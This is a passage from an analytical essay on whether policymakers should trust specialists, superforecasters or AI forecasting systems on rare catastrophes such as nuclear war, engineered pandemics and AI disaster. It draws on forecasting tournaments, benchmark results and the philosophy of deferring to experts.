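The heads of AI companies expected faster progress than the panel did. Murphy and colleagues report that they predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average LEAP expert gave only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look like the survey's rapid-progress scenario. Todd thinks the company heads have come closest so far and were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months typically took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, scores them more harshly. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, and the misses include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any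 human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. But the site collects the most prominent claims, which are not a fair sample, and it counts predictions that come true late as wrong. A year's delay matters much more to a minister writing next year's budget than to one planning a power grid.

Like the intelligence agencies before the invasion of Ukraine, company leaders have private information, since they see their own models before the public does. They also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. Even without that incentive, their accuracy would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because people who expected AI to advance slowly seldom founded AI companies. The same leaders would have made much the same forecasts if progress had stalled, and they would have been badly wrong. Their record since 2025 is a good reason to ask them for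 evidence, but a weaker reason to adopt their forecasts.

### AI and biological weapons

Forecasting an AI ability too late matters most when the ability is dangerous. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median specialist gave a 0.3% chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

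Most participants in both groups did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran it, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists as of April 2025. The condition in the question had therefore been met, and the specialists' own forecast implied that officials should have been planning on 1.5%. Most participants had been wrong about the date, though no one's view of epidemics had changed.

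Later evidence complicates this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report on a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, the researchers asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

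| Forecaster | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The groups were small, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The virologists also erred mainly about people, expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed without any AI, perhaps because skilled people forget how hard their work is to learn. AI gave no detectable help. The virologists had expected it to raise the success rate by a third and the superforecasters had expected it to double the rate, so by one measure the virologists were no worse at predicting AI's effect.

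The 77 also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, using a slightly wider definition than the earlier study's. AI had passed the virology test months before, so their median would have been nearer 1.5% if they had agreed with the earlier panel. They may not have known about the test, or they may have doubted that it showed much about what a beginner could do in a lab. After they saw the trial's results, their median fell to 0.2%. An official who had raised the estimate fivefold in the spring of 2025 would have had good reason to reverse most of that increase, although a repeat trial with newer models could have a different result.

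### From abilities to catastrophe

The specialists' better record on AI benchmarks is some reason to move toward their view of how capable AI will become, but a much weaker reason to accept their view of how many people AI will kill. By LEAP's numbers, someone who shared the median expert's views, and whom recent events had completely converted from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress, would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 only from 2% to 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%. Benchmark scores can't close that gap, because the two sides disagree about what happens after AI becomes powerful.

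What happens then depends heavily on politics, which the people with the best records on AI have predicted less well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews the predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2021 about the following five years. The technical ones mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes and the size of the largest training run in 2024. The political and cultural ones mostly failed, including a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps. *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, has been roughly right about the technology, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and they still compete with each other.

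## Does accuracy on short-run questions show whom to trust on rare disasters?

Kokotajlo forecast technology much better than politics, so a good record on one kind of question does not necessarily carry over to another. The XPT allows a wider check because its participants forecast both near-term events whose outcomes are now known and disasters that may never happen. Researchers can see whether the people who forecast the near-term events well held a particular view of the disasters.

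### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute now lists 172 questions, apparently because it counts each date or part of the original 59 separately.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. The results therefore clearly separate superforecasters and specialists from the public,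 but not from each other.

Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Individual participants did not beat the no-change or trend rules. There is weak evidence that the median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules' success does not justify using them to forecast catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no change will score well every year until a catastrophe happens.

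The institute also sorted participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero. This result doesn't support trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their skill, or the specialists' fears because they forecast AI benchmarks better.

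But a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. In the Good Judgment Project, which asked about 100 questions a year, forecasters' accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. A standard formula for shortening a test implies that 38 questions of the same kind would give a correlation of about 0.41. At that level of noise, a measured correlation with another variable would be about 64% of the true one (the square root of 0.41), so a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as about 0.19. The XPT's questions were probably less informative than this estimate assumes, because several of them depended on the same surprise about AI. The result is good evidence against a strong link between accuracy and worry, but weaker evidence against a modest one.

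The questions also resolved within three years. Superforecasters earned that label on even shorter-range questions, since most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy.

### The arithmetic of rare events

More questions would help, but far fewer of them bear on rare disasters than one might expect. Suppose one group gives each of a series of dangers a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. When a danger fails to materialise, the first group had given that outcome 99% and the second 95%. The evidence favours the first group by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A policymaker who started out undecided would need *n* such cases to reach odds of ten to one, where

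(0.99/0.95)ⁿ = 10, so n = ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 56

A single disaster shifts the odds fivefold toward the second group, because it had given the disaster a 5% chance and the first group had given it 1%. That cancels the evidence for the first group from 39 cases without a disaster.

The 56 cases also have to be independent, and none can end in disaster. If the true chance is 1%, there is a 43% chance of at least one disaster in 56 cases. With exactly one disaster, the odds in favour of the 1% group would be only about two to one. The nuclear forecasts covered about 21 years, so 56 periods of that length without a disaster would take more than a thousand years.

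The same calculation works for any question both groups have answered. The last two columns show how much each outcome should shift the odds between the groups.

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists | Shift toward superforecasters if it does not happen | Shift toward specialists if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% | 1.04 | 5 |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.11 | 5.6 |
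| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% | 1.09 | 9 |
| AI reaches Olympiad gold by 2025 (it did) | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.07 | 3.7 |

The Bostrom question, from the XPT, will be among the next to resolve. If the answer is no, the superforecasters will look right, but the policymaker should trust them only slightly more, because a group that gives low probabilities to rare events can have an excellent record for decades even if those probabilities are off by a factor of five.

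Forecasts of rare disasters can be tested sooner by pooling many unrelated dangers and checking how often events given a 1% chance happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* did something similar with about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates across 12 subjects, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A million questions are enough to measure calibration precisely, but policymakers still have to judge whether good calibration on the average question extends to the gravest ones.

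### Scoring people before the outcome is known

Because outcomes take so long to arrive, Karger and colleagues proposed tournaments that keep scoring people on short-term questions while testing other ways to advance long-term debates. Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used, rewards people for predicting another group's answer, which substitutes for the missing outcome. If both groups are capable and trying to be accurate, working out the right answer is a good way to predict what the other group will say.

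The score is available immediately, and it can distinguish well between small probabilities. On the log odds scale, 1% and 5% are 1.65 apart, about the same distance as between 50% and 84%.

Reciprocal scoring works less well when one group knows how the other thinks. A specialist who believes the true chance is 5%, but expects superforecasters to say 1% because they start from base rates, should answer 1% when asked to predict their forecast. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the superforecasters predicted the specialists' median better than the specialists themselves did, yet their own median was 1%, so they knew what the specialists thought and disagreed. A high reciprocal score shows that someone understands both camps, which is useful in an adviser, but it is weak evidence about which camp is right.

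An early-warning indicator is a nearer event that should be more likely if one group is right about the distant one. In the nuclear survey, the median specialist thought a deadly conflict between Russia and the United States by 2030 was about 2.8 times as likely as the median superforecaster did (5% against 1.8%). If the conflict happens, the odds should shift toward the specialists by that factor. But the groups would still be about five times apart on the chance of catastrophe, because both expected such a conflict to triple the risk. The indicator tests their views on how wars start, but much of their disagreement is about how far a war would spread. Indicators for AI had a similar limit, since even the strongest would on average have closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

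Policymakers can also use indicators to find contradictions in a forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and says a certain warning sign would raise it to 10%. The warning sign can then have at most a 10% chance, because anything higher would by itself push the overall figure above 1%. If the forecaster gives the warning sign a 20% chance, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. A policymaker can check any adviser this way by asking for the three numbers.

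A conditional question asks for the probability of a disaster if a named event happens first. The biosecurity study that asked about AI and epidemics used this design, and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how various safeguards would change the risk. Once AI matched the top virologists, officials knew that the specialists' forecast of 1.5% a year applied rather than their 0.3%. But the 1.5% is almost impossible to check. Each year without an epidemic would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only 1.012, so it would take about 190 such years to reach odds of ten to one.

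Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the difference in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Forecasters might, for example, predict more deaths if a government closes schools, because governments close schools when an outbreak is already bad. A minister who thought the forecast meant that closing schools causes deaths could keep them open and make the outbreak worse.

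### Percentages and odds

All these methods rely on people's estimates, and for very rare events those estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask. When the institute asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, its estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold change. The XPT's specialists and superforecasters differed only about eightfold on extinction caused by AI.

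On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the smallest natural answer, so someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance may write 1% and overstate their own belief a hundredfold. Coarse scales can also push answers down. In the 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, participants answered in steps of ten percentage points, and most of their answers were zero. Many members of the public probably have no firm belief about extinction to report in any format.

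An inexpensive survey could test whether this explains part of the gap between specialists and superforecasters. Both groups would answer in both formats and also estimate the chances of a few rare events with known frequencies. For example, the chance that a flood will kill a particular American this year is less than one in a million, so someone who puts it at 0.5% is probably overstating the nuclear risk too.

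### AI forecasters and ForecastBench

AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on standard tests, and they can answer thousands of questions. They belong to neither the generalists nor the specialists, so they might seem able to settle which group to trust on rare disasters.

Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench from questions about future events, so that AI systems cannot have learned the answers in training. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, generated by computer from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions, which come from forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events.

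In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference as large as the observed one would be unsurprising between equally accurate forecasters. That does not prove that they are equal, and the institute warned that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

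Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The comparison also relies on a statistical adjustment to carry a two-year-old score forward, and the institute agrees that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

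A more serious problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price of each market question from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and both beat the price when each was tested on its own.

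The institute's own simple models did much better when given the price. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9.

This matters for catastrophes because they have no useful market price. A contract that pays out after a tenth of humanity dies is worth little, so its price would not reflect what traders believe. Dominus also found that half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and that forecasters did worse against the market on these than on questions priced near 50%. ForecastBench therefore contains many unlikely events, but its forecasters usually had a good estimate beforehand of how likely those events were.

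### Professionals against bots

A Metaculus contest avoids some of these problems because current human professionals answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. The professionals were chosen for their strong records on the site. In the spring 2026 season, they had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*).

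Metaculus compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots. If a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
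| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

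That season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Adding weak forecasters can make a median worse, so a ministry that combines AI forecasts needs to screen the systems, as the Good Judgment Project screened people.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. The evidence supports him on questions like those on Metaculus, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Nearly all of these resolve within months.

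AI systems may be weaker on the kinds of question that bear on policy. In about November 2025, the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought, as of November 2026, that AI systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. Like human forecasters, AI systems also tend to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced such a solution in September.

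### What AI models forecast about catastrophe

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by leading AI models, initially GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The dashboard shows the median of the four. The table compares the dashboard's first forecasts with those of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June, as the institute reported at the launch.

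| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models gave higher risk estimates than the experts at every date, but their estimates were as far apart as those of the nuclear specialists and superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The headline figure of 6% therefore depends on which four models are included. The institute chooses one model from each family based on general ability on AI benchmarks rather than forecasting record, and the four do not include Cassi's system, the top performer on ForecastBench.

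The four models' forecasts are also not independent, so they may share errors that taking the median would not remove. Their developers trained them on much of the same text, including decades of argument about dangerous AI. Their web searches can also return the published forecasts of the experts and superforecasters whose disagreement they might be used to settle. If the models rely on those forecasts, treating AIRO as a third opinion would count some human opinions twice.

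Waiting will not show whether the models are right either. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2050, that will favour the LEAP experts' 2% forecast over the models' 6% by a factor of only 1.04, about as much as reaching 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe would favour the superforecasters over the nuclear specialists.

AIRO also includes an early-warning indicator. The models forecast the best AI system's score on a combined index of benchmarks in six months, then estimate how much a higher score would change their risk forecasts. If the score reached the top quarter of each model's forecast distribution, their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise 42%, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The March 2027 index result will show whether the models predicted AI progress well, but not whether progress of that size justifies a 42% increase in the estimated risk.

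AI systems could still improve the evidence on rare events, because researchers can ask them far more questions than any person would answer. Researchers could give a system thousands of unrelated dangers, each with a chance of a few per cent within a year, and check after a year whether its 1% forecasts came true about 1% of the time. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to study cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see what would have happened otherwise. This lets them score a forecast that, for example, an alliance would cut the chance of war from 5% to 1%. Passing such tests would be some reason to trust an AI system's low probabilities, but policymakers would still have to judge how far results from Freeciv apply to nuclear war.

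## How can a non-expert justify deferring to one group?

Short-run scores don't show which group to trust on rare disasters, so a policymaker needs other reasons to defer. Deciding which expert to trust is an old problem in philosophy. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice who doesn't know enough about a subject to rely on their own opinion has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

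Non-experts can look for evidence about the experts, since they can't settle the question by working through the subject. Goldman lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some favour the specialists and others the calibrated generalists.

### Arguments and agreement

Anyone can check some of an expert's claims, but others make sense only to people in the field. For example, the nuclear specialist Peter Scoblic disputed the Samotsvety forecasters' estimate of the danger to London. An official can look up whether the hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963, as Scoblic said, and a treasury economist can confirm the forecasters' point that a few high answers dominate an arithmetic mean. But no official can check how likely Russia would be to attack London in a war.

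A novice can also watch how experts debate. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Scoblic and the forecasters came out about even on this test, because each corrected the other. Specialists will usually do better in front of a minister, since they can explain how a danger works and take detailed questions about it. But quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating, and Tetlock found that experts who spoke to the media more often were more overconfident.

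Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a specialist is 60% likely to raise an alarm if a danger is serious and 30% likely if it is not. One alarm doubles the odds that the danger is serious. Three alarms from specialists who judged separately multiply the odds by eight. If two of the three only repeat the third, the odds still just double. Goldman uses the example of a guru and blind followers to show that a second believer adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

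Agreement within either group is weaker evidence than the group's size suggests. Many of the XPT's specialists came from the same social movement, while superforecasters discuss forecasts with each other and share the habit of starting from base rates. If base rates are misleading for a new risk, they will mislead most superforecasters. Agreement between the two groups is better evidence because they reached their views more independently. In the 2024 nuclear survey, both groups ranked a crisis communications network and reviews to prevent accidental use highest. An official has more reason to trust that shared advice than either group's probability estimate.

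### Qualifications, interests and records

Specialists have stronger credentials, such as degrees, professional posts and peer-reviewed papers. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, since senior people in a field award them to newcomers who have mastered what the field considers fundamental. A virologist's credentials show knowledge of virology, but examiners usually haven't asked the virologist for probabilities. Superforecasters have a certificate too, but it reports only their forecasting scores, so treating it as separate from their track record would count the same evidence twice.

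The evidence on interests modestly favours the generalists. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored reports. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to study drugs that already look promising. A field can also exaggerate its findings when its funding depends on them, and a novice will struggle to notice because the people best placed to object belong to the same field.

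Nuclear and AI safety researchers may attract more money when people think the danger is grave. Superforecasters answer questions on dozens of subjects, so they have less at stake in any one of them, though the value of their label depends on people trusting base rates. Proliferation specialists did not exaggerate the danger in Tetlock's 25-year study, so having an interest in the answer is a reason to look for bias, not proof of it. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more credible, such as a biosecurity researcher calling an outbreak unlikely or a superforecaster saying that base rates are unreliable.

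Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can judge some past answers without expert knowledge, because a claim that is hard to check at one time can be easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a method, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

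Superforecasters have far better track records. But Goldman's best examples of a track record are answers that no one could reach by luck, such as the steps that put a spacecraft on the moon. By contrast, someone who predicts that a rare disaster won't happen will nearly always be right, even without any skill.

Specialists also have track records, though not as forecasters. Virologists have developed effective vaccines, and engineers have built working warheads. These achievements justify trusting them on how a pathogen or a weapon behaves, but that behavior is only part of what determines the chance of a catastrophe.

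*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices will form better-justified beliefs by assessing rival experts' reliability. That doubt is reasonable for someone watching two strangers argue on television, but a minister can get more evidence. Goldman's example of a helpless novice is a juror, who can't leave the courtroom to look up the witnesses' past predictions. A government can look up its advisers' past predictions and, as in Roger Cooke's method, test its specialists on questions with known answers. The minister has to decide something anyway, and refusing to judge the advisers usually means following whoever spoke last or most confidently.

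### More evidence or better judgment

People may trust an adviser because the adviser has evidence they lack, or because the adviser is better at interpreting evidence. Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* calls the first kind of adviser a database expert and the second an analyst expert. An adviser can be one without being the other. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) describes a weather forecaster who has plenty of data but is too drunk to interpret it.

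Elga then considers a forecaster who is sober and skilled but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5%, you shouldn't adopt her 5%. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a guru. Where *P* is your probability, *P′* is the adviser's, *H* is the claim and *X* is your extra information, the two rules are:

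- Full deference: P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H)
- Treating the adviser as a guru: P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H, given X)

Like the cloud seeder, a minister with secret intelligence knows something the forecasters don't. In the nuclear survey, superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2045 at 1%, and said that a deadly conflict between Russia and the United States would roughly triple it. A minister who trusted their judgment completely and learned in secret that such a conflict had begun should use about 3%. Officials can often get this number without revealing the secret by including the event in a list of hypothetical questions.

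Specialists can perhaps be seen as database experts and generalists as analyst experts, and several earlier results fit this division. The agencies that warned about Ukraine had evidence that the public forecasters lacked. The clinicians Lewis Goldberg studied had useful knowledge but applied it so inconsistently that simple models of their own judgments outperformed them. The virologists knew far more than superforecasters about laboratory work but were worse at estimating how many beginners would complete it. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts have much the same biases.

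If specialists simply knew more and generalists simply weighed evidence better, a government could brief the generalists on everything the specialists know and then adopt their forecast. The XPT came close to testing this, and the superforecasters did not move toward the specialists, which suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about what the evidence meant. That would favor deferring to the generalists if they are better at weighing evidence. But their skill comes from questions with past cases and prompt answers, and nobody has shown that it works on questions without them.

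Specialists sometimes also weigh evidence better. In the proliferation study, they were much better than the generalists at predicting which countries would build a bomb, partly because they knew which facts mattered. On AI, everyone could see the benchmark scores, but the XPT's specialists interpreted them better than the superforecasters did. Knowing a subject includes knowing how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so Mizrahi's claim is too strong for at least these two subjects.

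Some knowledge also can't be conveyed in a briefing, such as the neonatal nurses' feel for signs of infection that no textbook listed. The case for treating generalists as the better judges is therefore good when the relevant facts are easy to write down and similar events have happened before. It is much weaker when understanding the evidence takes years of working with it.

### When advisers disagree

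Few advisers deserve complete deference. Elga, for example, would believe a forecaster who predicted snow but not one who predicted that it would rain eggplants. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve complete deference, because the person choosing the adviser may have chosen badly.

Elga argues that when an adviser deserves partial trust, you should decide how far to trust them separately from the question in dispute. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, and you disagree about which horse won. If you were entitled to be 70% sure that you were right, then after a hundred such disagreements you could infer that your friend had made about 70 of the mistakes, and that you were the better judge, without ever learning the results. Elga calls this absurd, and concludes that each of you should think the other equally likely to be right.

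A minister who sides with the superforecasters on ten dangers can easily mistake those ten cases for evidence of their good judgment, but agreeing with them doesn't show that they were right. Ministers can avoid this by deciding how much to trust each group before seeing its estimate. A minister who first hears that one group puts a risk at 5% and the other at 1% may pick whichever number suits the budget and then find reasons to trust that group.

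Elga's rule lets people take into account how implausible an answer is. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates that each share is $28 while the other gets $280, the friend who got $28 can be confident, because people who do such sums know that absurd answers usually come from errors. A minister may likewise discount an extreme forecast, but only if extreme forecasts from that source have tended to be mistaken.

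This reasoning also helps explain why months of argument changed so few minds. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of the related questions, so she has no reason to treat Beth as equally reliable on abortion. People who disagree about AI catastrophe also disagree about how fast the world normally changes and whether survival or extinction is the outcome that requires many things to happen. Each side can reasonably think the other is often wrong about these related questions. A minister without firm views on them can't dismiss either side for that reason, and has to rely on what else is known about the two groups.

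Elga also describes a rival view that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may stick to their conclusion. This may be true of the specialists and superforecasters themselves, but it doesn't help a minister who can't tell which group assessed the evidence correctly.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about how a person should treat an authority's view. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argued in 2012 that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light even when in a hurry, without weighing the hurry against the law.

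The main argument for replacement is about accuracy, and Lackey (2018) sets it out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before rejecting it. If an authority is right more often than you are, and you give its view extra weight without always following it, you make mistakes at its rate when you follow it and at your own, higher rate when you overrule it. So you would do better to follow it every time. Zagzebski supports this with an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

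Lackey replies that you could always follow the authority without discarding your own reasons, by letting its view outweigh them. You could do even better by following it except when its answer is plainly wrong. If a doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you would need your other beliefs to recognize the error. Someone who stops collecting other evidence is left with very little if the authority turns out to be unreliable.

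Lackey views experts as advisers whose testimony always counts as evidence alongside everything else. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way. They hear experts for the prosecution and the defence, and nobody tells them to adopt one expert's opinion without considering the rest.

The two views give very different guidance when authorities conflict. If the specialists' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% each replace all the minister's other reasons, the minister can't weigh one against the other, and as Lackey points out, it isn't clear what the minister should do instead. Believing both is contradictory, and believing neither ignores what both groups know. If the minister treats the two groups as advisers, their disagreement is more evidence. Lackey adds that a person who can't tell which adviser is right can still tell which one explains the issues clearly and listens to questions. That is a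 good way to choose someone to learn from but a poor way to choose a probability, since an adviser can explain the issues clearly and still give a bad estimate.

Raz's argument still applies to a minister's own hunch about the chance of nuclear war, which has no track record. In the XPT, even educated members of the public forecast far worse than both groups, so a minister who mixes in a personal guess will probably make the estimate worse. The argument doesn't apply to the choice between the groups, because neither has a record of being right more often about catastrophes. A minister can reasonably replace the hunch with the two groups' forecasts while still weighing the groups against each other.

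### Are the generalists trespassing?

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested both claims and found no such effects. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of a trespasser, an expert who passes judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. Critics could make the same charge against a superforecaster with no background in physics or strategy who estimates the probability of nuclear war.

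Experts who make judgments outside their field usually defend this by saying that their skills carry over. Ballantyne doubts that skills often do. In a 1941 repeat of an older experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But the two tasks were very similar, and skills often fail to transfer when tasks differ more. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Ballantyne thinks that people should show a record in the new field before claiming that their skills work there, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should have to demonstrate it.

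Superforecasters have more of a track record than most people who make judgments outside their own field. Goldman (2018) defines expertise by what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill, and by that definition forecasting is itself a field of expertise. The superforecasters' accuracy also held up over hundreds of questions about many countries and topics, so their skill transfers between subjects when the answers arrive within months. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 is much further from the questions they practised on, in both subject and time horizon.

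Ballantyne also describes how people apply skills where they don't fit. Experimenters asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters of them gave a number. One fifth-grader explained that he only had to add. Some forecasters made a similar mistake when they used human mathematicians' record on the Millennium Prize Problems to estimate what AI would do.

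The specialists are also trespassing on other fields. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. The chance of nuclear war is one such question, because estimating it requires knowledge of weapons and politics as well as skill with small probabilities. A physicist who knows how a warhead works is outside their field when estimating how often governments lose control of a crisis. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* questions who gets to decide which experts have authority on a question, and criticizes Ballantyne for overlooking the good that outsiders can do. On catastrophic risks, one advantage of outsiders is that they did not choose their careers because they feared the danger.

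Ballantyne recommends that people who venture into another field work with a colleague from that field who can test their answers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think such trespassers have the skills and evidence they need more often than most philosophers allow, but must also know how and to whom to defer. By deferring, they mean taking a field's opinions and debates very seriously, which doesn't require adopting its probabilities. The nuclear superforecasters seem to have met part of this condition, since they predicted the specialists' median forecast better than the specialists did. A policymaker can check the rest by asking generalists which specialists they read and what evidence would make them accept the specialists' forecast.

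### Giving the public reasons

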